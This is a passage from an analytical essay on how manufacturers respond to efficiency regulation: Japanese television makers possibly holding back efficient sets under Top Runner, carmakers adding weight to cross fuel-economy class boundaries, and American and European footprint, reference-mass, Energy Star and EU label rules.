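| Only its rivals | −$0.015 million | −$0.195 million |

As the last row shows, the leader lost slightly even when the rule applied only to its rivals. Its profit margins rose a little because some cheap, inefficient sets disappeared, but the rivals' improved sets took some of its customers. Ratcheting up could be profitable only if the last row were positive and large enough to outweigh the row above it. To make up for the restrictions on its own products, the leader's market share would have had to grow by 21.5% in the lower-resolution market and by 154% in full HD.

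These figures suggest that firms hold back for a different reason than in Michaelis and Ziesemer's two-firm model, where the standard never restricts the leader's single product. A Japanese television maker sold about 34 models in an average month, including inefficient ones that a stricter standard would force it to redesign or withdraw. Almost all of its loss came from this effect on its own models.

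This difference affects how well it works to base each firm's target on other firms' products. That remedy does little good in the two-firm model when one firm is clearly ahead. But in the television market, if these estimates are right, it would have removed almost all of the incentive to hold back, because a maker's best set would no longer have tightened the limit on its own cheaper sets.

In the simulations, the actual standard left society about $110 million a year worse off in an average product group than a very loose limit of 80% would have. Consumers gained about $191 million and the reduction in carbon emissions was worth about $4 million, but the makers lost about $305 million, mainly because they spent more on developing efficient models. Society gained from the standard in the two-firm model, which has no fixed costs.

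The size of this loss is doubtful. The study puts the average maker's total profit at $96 million a year, or $576 million for all six. But a loss of $305 million in each of the four main product groups would total about $1.2 billion, twice the six makers' combined profit. The estimated fixed costs may be too high, particularly for lower-resolution sets. The study puts one maker's typical fixed cost for a single lower-resolution model at about $70 million, but the average maker's fixed costs for its whole range at $175 million a year.

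### Why the 2018 version dropped ratcheting up

In 2016, Amano thought makers had motives both to loosen the standard and to tighten it. Lower-resolution sets close to the future target were on sale by January 2009, but hardly anyone bought them. In the six months before the standard was settled, sets above 80% made up no more than 2% of sales in either lower-resolution group. A maker might offer such a set to tighten the standard for its rivals.

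The 2016 version described the simulations needed to test this idea but didn't report their results. Amano and Ohashi reported them in 2018 and concluded that ratcheting down was common and that no maker had a reason to ratchet up. The efficient makers would have offered their best lower-resolution sets for ordinary commercial reasons, regardless of any effect on the standard.

The estimates of how much buyers would pay for efficiency also changed. In the 2016 version, households would pay $37 to $51 for a 10-point improvement in efficiency, which saves about $74 in electricity over ten years. In the 2018 version, they would pay $157 to $260. Only the 2016 version separately estimated how much buyers valued the stars on a set's energy label, so the 2018 figures probably include some of that value. Amano and Ohashi acknowledge that the 2018 figures may also include the value of the better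 design and features that often come with an efficient set.

This affects the case against ratcheting up, because a tighter rule hurts rivals less when buyers will pay for what it requires. If buyers valued it less, the leader might gain from tightening the rule for its rivals, especially since the estimated effect was close to zero. But the gain would have to be large to outweigh the leader's loss from restrictions on its own range, which in the lower-resolution market was nearly 100 times the effect of restrictions on its rivals. The finding that makers preferred a looser standard is therefore better supported than the finding that they gained nothing from burdening their rivals.

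### How strong is the evidence of holding back?

The government didn't announce the standard until 2010, a year after the date the study uses. Amano and Ohashi argue that makers knew earlier, partly because an industry group supplied the data. The targets support the study's date because they closely follow the best sets available before February 2009. If officials had used the July figures, two of the full-HD targets would have been about 30% higher. This shows roughly when officials stopped counting new products. But makers could have held back a set on purpose only if they knew in advance that the deadline was coming. Their involvement in collecting the data makes it likely that they knew, but doesn't prove it.

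A greater difficulty is that a sudden technical improvement would look much like makers ceasing to hold back. The model allows costs in general to fall by an average of 2% to 3% a month, but not for a sudden drop in the cost of efficiency in early 2009. Few companies supplied full-HD panels, which might explain why makers had similar costs, but it also means that a better panel from one supplier could have improved several makers' sets at once. Japan accounted for only a few per cent of world television sales, so panel suppliers had little reason to plan around its deadline, but a new panel could have arrived at that time by chance. It would help to know whether the same makers were already selling more efficient sets abroad.

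The model also treats the standard as a minimum for every set, but makers had to meet an average. Amano and Ohashi defend this by pointing out that few sets fell below 100% of the standard as the target year approached. But an average would have let a maker keep an inefficient model by selling more of its efficient ones. A tighter standard would then have cost the maker less than the model assumes, so it would have had less reason to hold back on efficiency. We can't tell how much less from the sales data, which end in March 2012, the month before the standard took effect, so every profit figure under the standard comes from a simulation.

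The limits in *Top Runner Program* cast doubt on another assumption, that the best set in each product group determined that group's target independently. Full HD adds 15 kWh in every size and speed category, and each extra function always adds 12 kWh. Officials seem to have drawn one curve and moved it up or down by fixed amounts. If so, one outstanding set might have changed the limits for several groups, or had little effect on any of them, and a maker would have found it harder to predict what it would gain by waiting.

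The model also assumes that makers expect the best set on the market to stay the best until the deadline. In practice, each of the six makers beat the existing best set in at least one product group. A maker that expected a rival to release a better set would have had less reason to hold back its own, so the model may overstate the benefit of waiting.

The evidence makes it plausible that full-HD efficiency jumped because makers had been holding back, and the simulations give a reasonable account of why they would have wanted to. But the evidence doesn't rule out that a new generation of panels caused the jump. Neither version of the study cites a maker's internal plans or a finished set that a maker kept off the market, either of which would be more direct evidence.

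### What early success means

Products covered by the programme often became more efficient than officials had expected. The government's guide reports that television efficiency improved by 60.6% between the 2008 and 2012 fiscal years, against an expected 37%. Older cathode-ray televisions had improved by 25.7% by 2003, against an expected 16.4%. Fluorescent lighting improved by 35.7%, more than twice the expected amount. The guide credits manufacturers' efforts and claims that every product category did better than expected, but its own figures include exceptions. One group of home air conditioners, for example, improved by 16.3%, short of the expected 22.4%.

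Michaelis and Ziesemer's less flattering reading is that makers had been holding back. This is harder to judge for televisions because the starting year, Japan's 2008 fiscal year, ran from April 2008 to March 2009 and so includes almost all the months when makers may have been holding back. If they were, some of the 60.6% improvement came from releasing sets they could have sold earlier.

The television figures also support the other explanation, that officials underestimated progress. In the five groups in the table, the best sets available in January 2009 were between 96% and 104% of the 2012 target. Officials had therefore added at most about 4% for more than three years of progress, while the average new set was improving by about 22 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would pass the target less than two years after 2008. Some of this improvement may have come from sets that makers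 had held back, but even targets set at the higher July 2009 figures of 132% and 133% would have been too low to stay ahead of the market, since the average new television reached 140% in 2011.

Energy labels gave makers another reason to go beyond the target. Shops had to show each television's efficiency on a scale of one to five stars, and in April 2011 the requirement for five stars rose from 100% of the target to 155%. Amano estimated that buyers would pay more than $500 extra for a five-star set over a four-star one, about twice the average saving on electricity. Makers designed some sets to barely qualify for the next star. The labels were part of Japan's wider efficiency policy, so defenders can fairly count their effect as a success, but that effect doesn't show that the target was demanding.

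The labels also worked against the incentive to hold back, because they let a maker earn more from an efficient set as soon as it went on sale. Some governments go further and pay a large reward, known as a "golden carrot", to the firm that introduces the most efficient product. Amano and Ohashi note that this can compensate the firm for the tighter standard that follows, but at considerable cost to the government.

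## Fuel-economy targets that depend on a car's weight or size

For decades, Japan has set lower fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. A car maker can therefore get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier, without holding back a better product or waiting for officials to review the market. Japan's television limits similarly allowed more electricity for bigger screens, but this was much harder to exploit because a maker couldn't pass off a 32-inch set as a 40-inch one.

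There is stronger evidence that carmakers add weight to get easier targets than that television makers hold back on efficiency. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises, so cars deliberately made heavier should cluster just past each step, which anyone can check with a list of car weights.

### A few kilograms below a step

In an invented example, cars under 1,320 kg have a target of 18 kilometres per litre, and cars in the next class up have a target of 17. One model weighs 1,312 kg and does 17.2. Its maker could improve its fuel economy by 0.8 kilometres per litre, which might require a new engine or gearbox, or add 8 kg of equipment to move the car into the next class. The heavier car might do only 17.15, but it would beat its new target. Over 10,000 km a year, it would use about 583 litres of fuel, compared with 556 if the maker had met the original target.

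Weight-class boundaries are usually 120 kg apart under the newer Japanese standards and were 250 kg apart under the older ones, so a maker that adds weight to cross a boundary should stop just past it.

The maker's gain depends on the policy. The main standard applies to the average of all the cars a maker sells, so if this model accounts for a tenth of sales, the extra 8 kg lowers the average the maker must reach by only 0.1 kilometres per litre. In 2009 the government added a financial incentive that applied to each model separately. If a model was near a boundary, buyers' eligibility for the incentive could depend on a few kilograms.

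Konishi and Managi, in *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?*, put the fine for missing the main standard at only one million yen per firm, or about $10,000. They think makers take the standard seriously anyway because they fear for their reputation and their sales to public bodies. Mitsubishi Motors cared enough about its ratings to inflate them for nearly 20 models over about ten years, a scandal that came out in 2016.

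### Counting the cars at the steps

Ito and Sallee used government data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The data covered between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year, with weights recorded to the nearest 10 kg. At each boundary they found more than twice as many cars as at the surrounding weights. The excess appeared only in the 10 kg band right at the boundary, which suggests that makers can control weight precisely. Kei cars, the smallest Japanese cars, showed the same pattern, and their clusters also moved when the government redrew the classes.

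To estimate how many cars had gained weight, Ito and Sallee counted the cars in each 10 kg band and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bands at the boundaries. The curve gives a first estimate of how many cars would have been at each boundary anyway. This estimate is too low because the cars that moved to the boundary are missing from the lighter bands used to fit the curve. Ito and Sallee therefore raised the curve until it accounted for every car in the data, assuming that the extra cars at a boundary had come from below it.

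In the version published in 2018, they concluded that makers had increased the weight of 10% of Japanese vehicles, by an average of 110 kg, as UChicago News reported. The 10% figure is more secure than the 110 kg figure, since the clusters are visible in the raw data. The 110 kg figure depends on what the cars would have weighed without the rule, which nobody can observe. If the cars that gained weight had been spread evenly across their weight class, the average gain would have been 125 kg in a 250 kg class and 60 kg in a 120 kg class.

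Makers clearly responded to the steps, but something else caused most of the growth in the weight of Japanese cars. If a tenth of models gained 110 kg in response to the steps, that raised the average by 11 kg. The average weight of the models on sale rose by 236 kg between 2001 and 2013, from 1,241 kg to 1,477 kg, counting each model once regardless of sales.

### What redesigned models reveal

Ito and Sallee used the 2009 incentive to study how much it costs a maker to add weight compared with improving fuel economy. To qualify, a model had to reach the fuel economy required at its weight. A maker could improve a model's fuel economy, move it to a heavier class, or do both.

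Suppose a model weighs 1,300 kg and does 16.5 kilometres per litre, but its target is 18. At 1,320 kg, its target would be only 17. The maker can improve fuel economy by 1.5 kilometres per litre at the present weight, or add 20 kg and improve it by 0.5. If it adds the weight, doing so must be cheaper than gaining another kilometre per litre. Makers face a choice like this with every model they redesign, and different models start at different distances from their targets. Ito and Sallee compared models sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012 to estimate the cost of each kind of change.

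According to a summary of Ito and Sallee's 2015 draft, most models that gained the subsidy had become both heavier and more efficient, and they usually ended up just above the threshold. Some accounts of the study are more damning, such as a University of Chicago summary of the published article, which describes added weight as a way to comply "without significantly improving fuel economy". That fits the hypothetical car that gained 8 kg, but most of the redesigned models did become more efficient.

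It is unclear which targets these makers were aiming for. Konishi and Managi say that until 2012 the government tied its incentives to the older targets, adopted in 2001, whereas Ito and Sallee treat the subsidy as a reward for meeting the newer ones. If a maker redesigned a car to meet the older targets, its choice is weaker evidence of the costs that Ito and Sallee wanted to measure. The evidence from the clusters doesn't depend on this, since it comes from comparing car weights directly with the boundaries.

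The added weight harms other people, because heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to anyone they hit. Ito and Sallee estimated the safety cost at about $700 million a year in their February 2014 draft and about $1 billion in their September 2014 draft. Both figures combine the estimated weight gain with separate research on crash deaths and the value of a life, so they indicate little more than the rough size of the problem.

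### Steeper steps and slower progress

A carmaker that adds weight instead of improving its engines may also change how much it invests in better engines. Ito and Sallee's study of weights can't show such a change because it takes the available technology as given, but Konishi and Managi tried to measure the effect on investment.

The study used the government's 2007 revision, which replaced nine weight classes with sixteen. The new boundaries cut across the old ones, creating 24 weight bands in which the targets had changed in different ways. Adding weight to a car would lower its target steeply in some bands and only slightly in others. If makers add weight as a substitute for improving technology, technology should have improved more slowly in the bands where added weight lowered the target more.

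Konishi and Managi studied petrol cars launched in Japan between 2004 and 2012, excluding the years around the revision. They compared cars at steep and shallow steps before and after the revision, then adjusted for the same differences among cars whose targets had not become demanding. They also controlled for weight and engine power, so that a car that did worse only because it was heavier wouldn't count as a failure of technology.

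Each one-unit increase in their measure of steepness reduced the improvement in fuel economy by 13 to 19 percentage points and increased weight by 12 points. They estimate that the fuel economy of Japanese cars could have improved by about 60% over the period if weight and other features had stayed the same, so 19 points is nearly a third of that potential improvement. This would make a weight-based rule considerably more harmful than the added weight alone suggests. These results call for some caution because the study excludes hybrids. If makers of cars at steep steps were more likely to move their best engineers to hybrids, their petrol cars would have improved more slowly even if the makers' overall progress hadn't slowed.

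How much the target drops from one weight class to the next depends partly on which cars were already on sale, because the best car in each class sets that class's target. Suppose the best car in one class does 20 kilometres per litre and the best in the next class up does 19.5. A maker gains little by adding weight to move a car into the heavier class. If a rival then releases a lighter car that does 22, the gap between the targets grows from 0.5 to 2.5, and every other maker in the lighter class has a stronger reason to add weight. One maker's improvement could therefore lead its competitors to make their cars heavier instead of more efficient. This follows from how the targets work, but Konishi and Managi didn't test it.

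Car makers in Japan have met fuel-economy targets early, but this is only weak evidence that they don't hold back to avoid tougher standards. They met the 2001 targets in every weight class by 2005, five years early, and the government adopted tougher ones in 2007. They met those by 2012, three years early, and the next set followed in 2013. Firms that mainly feared the next standard would presumably have been slower. However, the best car in a class sets the next target, while compliance depends on a maker's average, so a maker can comply early by improving its ordinary cars and still keep an outstanding one off the market.

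### Air conditioners that became too big

Japanese air conditioners show how a standard that ignores size can encourage larger products. From the late 1990s, their efficiency targets depended on cooling capacity but not on the machine's size. The easiest way to make an air conditioner more efficient is to fit it with a larger case and a larger heat exchanger, the part that moves heat between the refrigerant and the air.

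Kubo, Watanabe and Kojima (2016), in *Should Energy Efficiency Be Traded Off for Other Product Attributes?*, tracked the size of air conditioners' wall-mounted indoor units. Until 1998, the front of the unit usually measured between 0.18 and 0.24 square metres in models with 2.5 kilowatts of cooling capacity, and larger units were no more efficient than smaller ones. From 1999, larger units were more efficient. A tougher efficiency minimum took effect in 2003, and the share of new models that exceeded it rose from 59% in 2002 to 83%. By 2007, the largest units measured about 0.28 square metres, roughly 17% more than the largest in 2000.

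Officials and manufacturers worried that the machines would no longer fit in Japanese homes. In 2006 the government divided models of up to 4 kilowatts into two groups and gave a lower target to units no more than 800 mm wide and 295 mm high. Makers soon concentrated on these smaller units, and by 2009 they made up most new 2.5-kilowatt models, although makers were still free to sell larger ones.

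Unlike Japan's car rule, which gives a maker an easier target if it makes its cars larger, the air-conditioner rule gave an easier target to makers that kept their products small. Kubo and colleagues think the change slowed the improvement in efficiency, and perhaps reversed it. The fall in measured efficiency after 2007 is not good evidence for this by itself, because the government had also changed its efficiency test, and a machine that does well on the new test may do worse on the old one.

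It isn't clear that the government needed to protect buyers from large indoor units. Kubo and colleagues found no sign in the sales data that buyers disliked them on average, though buyers did dislike large outdoor units. Some households with a narrow space above the window may still have had room only for a small indoor unit, even if most others didn't care about the size.

Kubo and colleagues also point out that manufacturers can use such worries to get weaker rules. Because manufacturers know more than officials about what customers want, they can argue convincingly that a strict standard would eliminate a valued feature and that products with this feature need their own class. Once the class exists, manufacturers can put more of their products in it.

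### The American footprint rule

The four largest car markets, which accounted for 64% of world sales in 2009, all adjusted their standards for weight or size, according to a table from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2021). Europe, China and Japan used weight, while the United States used *footprint*, the area of the rectangle between a vehicle's four tyres.

Under the 2012 targets, a Honda Fit, with a footprint of 40 square feet, had to reach 36.2 miles per gallon, while a Chrysler 300, at 53 square feet, had to reach 29.4. Each extra square foot lowered the target by about half a mile per gallon. If a car's wheels were five feet apart from side to side, moving the axles one inch further apart added about 0.4 square feet to the footprint and lowered the target by about 0.2 miles per gallon.

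American car makers had wanted a weight-based rule, but officials chose one based on size, measured by footprint. One reason, according to ICCT, was that a size-based rule rewards lighter materials. If a maker replaces steel panels with aluminium and the car loses 100 kg, the car uses less fuel, but under a weight-based rule its target also becomes tougher, which cancels part of the benefit. Under a footprint rule, the target stays the same and the maker keeps the whole gain. Footprint is also harder to change than weight, since an engineer can't move the wheels apart without redesigning much of the car.

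Some critics believe that the rule's real purpose was to help Detroit's manufacturers, which sold larger vehicles than their Asian competitors. ICCT replies that officials flattened the line for the largest light trucks, so that a very large pickup had the same target as a somewhat smaller one. This made the rule stricter for the biggest trucks than a continuous slope would have. Officials may still have meant to help Detroit, because even a partly flattened slope is easier on makers of large vehicles than a single target for everyone.

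Before there were results to examine, a 2012 study by Whitefoot and Skerlos, which Ito and Sallee describe, combined engineering estimates of design costs with a model of which cars people buy. It predicted that larger footprints would probably be a major part of the industry's response to tighter standards. This is much harder to check than the Japanese findings because the American target eases gradually as footprint increases, so there is no boundary at which enlarged cars would cluster.

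According to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures, the average vehicle footprint rose by a few per cent after 2008, partly because buyers moved from saloons to sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and pickups. Ito thinks policy played a substantial part in the move to bigger vehicles, and told UChicago News that "there is more driving their decisions than consumer preferences alone". But his evidence came from Japan, and according to the same article there was little concrete American evidence beyond the general trend.

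Consumer taste is a strong rival explanation for the growth of American cars, which began long before the footprint rule set easier targets for larger ones. Knittel (2012) estimated that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if weight and engine power had stayed at their 1980 levels. Makers instead used much of their technical progress to build heavier and more powerful vehicles, although larger cars then had the same target as smaller ones.

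The move to SUVs may also be due to the American standards, which treat many SUVs as light trucks and give light trucks easier targets than cars. A maker that replaces a saloon with an SUV may be responding to that division, to the footprint slope or to its customers. Researchers can't separate these motives using total sales. They could learn more by following individual models through their redesigns and checking whether footprints grew most in fleets that were struggling to meet their targets.

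The incentive to enlarge vehicles has weakened recently. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing a CAFE target to zero, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed its separate greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, which were also based on footprint. American law still provides for fuel-economy standards, but a maker that pays nothing for missing its target has little reason to lower that target by building bigger cars. If vehicles keep growing at the same rate, that will be some evidence that buyers' taste was the main cause of the growth.

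### Europe's moving reference mass

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars and adjusts the limit for their weight. In simplified form, a maker's target is

T + s × (M − M₀)

where T is the target for the whole market, M is the average mass of the maker's cars, M₀ is a reference mass, and s is the number of extra grams allowed for each extra kilogram. Until 2024 s was positive, so a maker whose cars were heavier than the reference got a looser target, and one whose cars were lighter got a tighter one. For 2025 onwards, a 2023 decision by the European Commission set s for cars slightly below zero, at about −0.0144, so makers of heavier cars now get slightly tighter targets.

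Regulators update the reference mass based on the average mass of cars sold. When s is positive and the reference stays fixed, the whole industry can loosen its targets by building heavier cars. Updating the reference later removes that gain, but an individual maker can still end up with a looser target.

Suppose a rule allows an extra 0.05 grams per kilometre for each kilogram of car weight, and a maker with 10% of the market adds 100 kg to all its cars. Its target loosens by 5 grams per kilometre. The market average rises by 10 kg, so when regulators update the reference weight, every maker's target tightens by 0.5 grams, including those of competitors that added no weight. The maker that added weight still has a target 4.5 grams looser than before.

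| Who adds 100 kg | Change in this maker's target before the update | Change in this maker's target after the update | Change in other makers' targets after the update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| This maker only | +5.0 g | +4.5 g | −0.5 g |
| Every other maker | 0 | −4.5 g | +0.5 g |
| Every maker | +5.0 g | 0 | 0 |

This maker's target ends up 4.5 grams looser if it adds 100 kg to its cars than if it doesn't, whatever other makers do. But if every maker adds the weight, all the targets return to their original levels and the cars are heavier.

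The reference follows an average, so no single firm can control it the way the maker of the best product can under Top Runner. Withholding one outstanding car does not change M₀. When s is positive, a maker with a large market share gains slightly less from adding weight than a small one does, because its added weight raises the average more.

Adding weight also raises a car's emissions. If 100 kg adds 6 grams per kilometre but loosens the target by only 5, the maker is worse off. A regulator can therefore remove the incentive to add weight by keeping s below the real effect of weight on emissions, though this also gives makers of heavy cars less of the relief they wanted from the rule. Since 2025 s has been negative, so a maker that adds weight gets a tighter target as well as higher emissions.

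Opponents of the European rule used Japan as a warning. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) argued that other advantages for kei cars, such as easier parking and lower taxes, had hidden how much Japanese vehicles were growing. T&E's *Japanese fleet gets heavier with weight-based standards* reports that, leaving aside changes in market share, Japan's cars became more than 6% heavier in the eight years after it introduced its system in 1998. But cars can become heavier for many reasons, and Ito and Sallee's results imply that only a small part of Japan's later growth came from makers moving cars to the boundaries. A rise in the average mass of European cars would be even harder to interpret, because the European line has no steps.

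ICCT reports that three research institutes advising the European Commission recommended basing the targets on footprint instead of weight. Ito and Sallee mention a common explanation for why European officials chose weight, which is that it favoured German makers, whose cars were relatively large, over French and Italian ones.

### Spreading the cost of compliance

The best economic argument for targets that depend on weight or size is that they spread the required improvement more evenly across cars. Suppose a small car does 18 kilometres per litre and a large one does 14, and the government wants them to average 18. Suppose also that the cost of improving either car is the square of its gain. Raising both cars by 2 costs 4 each, or 8 in total, whereas requiring every car to reach 18 means raising the large one by 4, which costs 16.

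If both cars must reach 18, the small one needs no improvement and the large one must improve by 4, at a cost of 16. If the targets depend on size and are set at 20 for the small car and 16 for the large one, each car must improve by 2, at a total cost of 8. The average is 18 in both cases.

A flat standard can achieve the same saving if firms can trade credits. Suppose the target stays at 18 for both cars, but the small car's maker can sell credits for any improvement beyond it. That maker raises its car to 20 and sells the extra 2 to the large car's maker, which improves its own car to 16. The total cost is again 8, and neither firm has a reason to build a larger car. In Ito and Sallee's theory, a regulator that allows trading should therefore not adjust the standard for weight or size.

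If carmakers can't trade compliance credits, it is worth adjusting the target for size, but by less than officials usually do. Officials fit the slope of the target to existing cars, which would be ideal only if makers never changed a car's size in response. When makers do respond, the waste grows roughly with the square of the slope, so doubling the slope causes about four times as much waste. The best slope leaves large cars with somewhat higher compliance costs than small ones.

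Ito and Sallee's published estimates for Japan support this ranking. The weight-based rule was cheaper than a flat standard without credit trading, but about twice as expensive as one with it. Their 2015 draft attributed 30% of the weight-based rule's cost to changes in weight. If that share also holds for the published figures, the rule would cost more than a flat standard with trading even if no maker had made its cars heavier. Weight is only a rough guide to how hard a car is to improve, while credit trading can shift improvements to the cars that are cheapest to improve, whatever their weight.

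The argument about spreading costs gives little support to the slope in the American footprint rule, because since 2012 firms that exceed their targets have been able to sell credits to firms that fall short. Some supporters argue instead that the rule makes driving safer by encouraging larger cars. Larger cars protect their own occupants but are more dangerous to everyone else, and a study by Jacobsen, cited by Ito and Sallee, found that the footprint rule made little difference to overall safety. Other supporters say that if makers can't comply by selling smaller cars, they have to adopt better technology, which their competitors can then copy. Konishi and Managi's results count against this argument in Japan, where progress was slowest when adding weight eased the target most.

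A better argument for adjusting standards for size is that regulators can't predict how large a car people will want. Kellogg shows in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty* that, given this uncertainty, a standard with some adjustment for size can always do better on average than a flat one. If fuel becomes cheap and buyers want bigger cars, a flat standard becomes much more expensive to meet, whereas one that adjusts for size loosens a little. But Kellogg finds that the best adjustment for fuel economy is probably small compared with the one in current policy.

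All these estimates of cost and benefit may also miss much of a standard's effect, because car makers sell similar designs in many countries. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) call this "attribute propagation" and find that it can make a policy's full effect much larger than its domestic effect. The Japanese fuel-economy policy they examined produced more than five times its domestic climate benefit once they counted its effects abroad, according to the university's energy policy institute, EPIC. Extra weight could spread abroad in the same way if a maker that makes a car heavier to cross a Japanese weight boundary sells the same car elsewhere.

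## Appliance labels and minimum standards in the United States and Europe

Japanese officials start from the best product on sale when they set a target. American and European officials also consider what firms sell, but tie their rules to it more loosely. Energy labels in both places become harder to earn once enough products qualify, and American officials revise minimum efficiency standards through reviews that take years. No single product determines the next limit under these rules, so the firm with the best product should have less reason to hold it back.

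### When the Energy Star line moves

Energy Star is a voluntary, pass-or-fail American label for efficient products, run by the EPA. For large appliances, the EPA usually requires a product to use a certain percentage less energy than the mandatory federal standard allows. Houde (2022) reports in *Bunching with the Stars* that the percentage for full-size refrigerators was 10% until January 2004, then 15%, and 20% from April 2008. If the federal standard allowed a refrigerator 600 kWh a year, it would have needed to use no more than 540 kWh, then 510, then 480 to earn the label.

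The EPA generally considers revising a label's requirements when certified products make up half or more of a category (Brucal and Roberts, 2017, *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?*). It usually announces the new requirement a year ahead, and existing models that fall short lose the label when it takes effect. One large retailer sold 2,752 refrigerator models in 2008, and 1,193 of them lost the label that April.

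Because the trigger is a share of the market, one outstanding refrigerator barely affects it. Suppose 48% of models have the label, and a maker with a fifth of all models improves a tenth of its range enough to qualify. The share reaches 50%, and a revision becomes likely. The maker could delay the revision by leaving those models as they are, but it would lose the benefit of the label on them, and its competitors would gain from the delay without making that sacrifice.

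The trigger affects only when the EPA reconsiders the threshold. Officials must still decide where to set the new one, and a very efficient model already on sale could persuade them that a stricter threshold is practical. A manufacturer might therefore have some reason to keep such a model off the market.

### Refrigerators that stop at the line

Houde studied how refrigerator makers responded to the label, using government records of the models on sale from 2003 to 2011. He compared each model's electricity use with its federal limit and found that the models clustered at two levels, just meeting the federal standard or just meeting the Energy Star requirement. When the EPA changed that requirement, the second cluster moved with it, much as Japanese cars moved to the new weight boundaries. Makers generally sold both kinds of refrigerator, so the clusters didn't come from some firms specialising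 in efficient models and others in cheap ones.

The label gives manufacturers a strong reason to meet the requirement but little reason to exceed it. In the earlier example, a refrigerator that uses 485 kWh a year misses the 480 kWh requirement. Cutting its use by 5 kWh saves the owner 60 cents a year at 12 cents per kWh, but it earns the label, which may add tens of dollars to the price. Cutting another 30 kWh saves the owner a further $3.60 a year but doesn't change the label.

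Between revisions, more and more models moved from the federal minimum up to the Energy Star line. Houde suggests that the label may have encouraged better technology, or that competition may have pushed makers to offer more efficient models. He had no similar market without a label for comparison, so it is hard to say how much efficiency would have improved anyway. But makers clearly designed many refrigerators to meet the Energy Star requirement.

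Few models went well beyond the requirement unless the EPA had announced a new one. Houde had argued in earlier work that a simple label can crowd out the highest-quality products, because buyers who look only for the label won't pay extra for anything better. He also mentions that makers may hold back better designs to keep the next requirement loose, citing Amano's work on Japanese televisions.

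Makers introduced models that met a new requirement in the same year it was announced. This resembles the jump in Japanese full-HD sets after officials settled the television standard, but a simpler explanation for refrigerators is that the announcement itself made the higher level worth reaching. The new models also tended to just meet the new requirement. If makers had been keeping much better designs in reserve, one might expect more models to exceed it, although makers could still have been holding some back for the next revision.

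### What buyers pay for the label

Houde estimated the label's effect on prices in three ways. He studied the refrigerators that lost the label in 2008, a smaller group that lost it in 2010 because a faulty test procedure had led makers to understate energy use, and pairs of models that differed only in how much electricity they used. All three methods gave a premium of 1% to 6%, or $15 to $90 on a $1,500 refrigerator.

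The 2008 revision is a useful test because the same refrigerator was on sale both with and without the label. Relative to other models, losing the label lowered the manufacturer's suggested price by 1.7% to 5.9% and the price customers paid by 0.9% to 2.9%, depending on the adjustments Houde made. The gap opened mainly because other refrigerators became more expensive, not because the models that lost the label suddenly dropped in price.

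The effect on suggested prices is better supported than the effect on the prices customers paid. When Houde left out refrigerators that had never had the label, the effect on suggested prices remained in all four versions of the analysis. But in three of the four, the effect on the prices customers paid was too small to distinguish from zero.

Certified refrigerators also had more features that have little to do with energy. About 25% of those that met the 2008 requirement had a stainless-steel finish, compared with 9% of models that never qualified. They were also more likely to have metal door handles and extra baskets. Some of this difference may be due to fashion, since models that met the latest requirement were probably newer. But it is also consistent with makers selling efficiency and expensive finishes together to richer households, which were more likely to buy certified models.

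The label's effect on quality is therefore less straightforward than its effect on electricity use. It gave makers a reason to produce more efficient refrigerators, but households that wanted an efficient model without the extras may have had fewer choices. Some buyers were also willing to pay much more for the label than they could expect to save on electricity.

Until 2010, makers could get most products certified by sending the EPA a list of those that met the requirement. After government investigators found the process too lenient, the EPA introduced independent testing for some products. When a label raises prices, makers have an incentive to report favourable figures as well as to build better refrigerators.

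### The European label's empty top class

The European Union also combines labels with minimum standards. *Weighed in the balance* (Brocklehurst, 2025) calls these the EU's two key regulatory policies for appliance efficiency. Unlike Energy Star, the European label is mandatory and has several grades, so an inefficient appliance that is still legal to sell must display its poor grade.

Under an earlier version of the label, so many products reached class A that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it. Regulation 2017/1369 brought back the scale from A to G. When the European Commission introduces or rescales a label, the regulation requires it to set the classes so that it expects no product to qualify for A at first and at least ten years to pass before most models do. If the technology is likely to improve quickly, the Commission leaves class B empty too.

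The European Commission must review a label with a view to rescaling if it expects further technical progress and estimates that either 30% of the units sold are in class A or 50% are in classes A and B together. After rescaling, an appliance can drop several classes without using more electricity.

Like the Energy Star trigger, these percentages give a single firm limited influence. If 28% of sales are in class A and a maker with a quarter of the market moves a tenth of its sales into that class, the share rises to 30.5% and the Commission has to review the label. A maker with 2% of the market would have to move all its sales into class A just to reach the trigger. The regulation counts units sold, so an advanced model that hardly anyone buys makes almost no difference.

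An empty class A gives the leading firm a reason to release a better product, because the first maker to reach it can advertise a grade that no competitor has.

The European label's seven classes also create six boundaries where a small improvement earns a better grade. This should give makers a reason to improve products just enough to cross a boundary, as some Japanese television makers did to earn an extra star. The boundaries could affect reported figures too, because European makers declare the energy use of their own products. If declared values clustered at the boundaries, independent tests would help show whether makers had designed products to reach those values or had measured them generously.

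### From label to legal minimum

American minimum standards apply to every new appliance in a category, whether or not buyers care about efficiency. Congress set the first national standards in 1987 for products including refrigerators and water heaters, and later laws added more (Mauer and Margolis 2026, *Appliance Efficiency Standards Lower Utility Bills and Cut Electricity Demand*). The Department of Energy must review the standards periodically. Each new rule takes about three years, during which officials estimate what the necessary technology would cost and how much energy it would save.

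Firms can take part directly in this process. Manufacturers and efficiency advocates jointly proposed the levels for the washing-machine standards that the department issued in January 2001, according to the Federal Register (2001). They described these levels as the highest that were technologically feasible and economically justified, which is the legal test. The first stage began in 2004 and required new washers to be 22% more efficient than those that barely met the existing standard. The second stage began in 2007.

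The standards use the modified energy factor, which divides a washer's capacity by the energy one load takes, including the energy to dry the clothes. A higher number means a more efficient washer. The table combines figures from Brucal and Roberts with the original minimum given in BuildingGreen's *DOE Clothes Washer Standards Raised*.

| From | Federal minimum | Energy Star requirement |
|---|---:|---:|
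| 2001 | 0.817 | 1.26 |
| 2004 | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| 2007 | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| 2009 | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| 2011 | 1.26 | 2.00 |

The 2007 minimum standard for new washers was the same as the 2001 requirement for Energy Star, a voluntary label. Models that already qualified for the label would have made it easier to argue that the level was achievable, though the match doesn't prove that officials copied the label.

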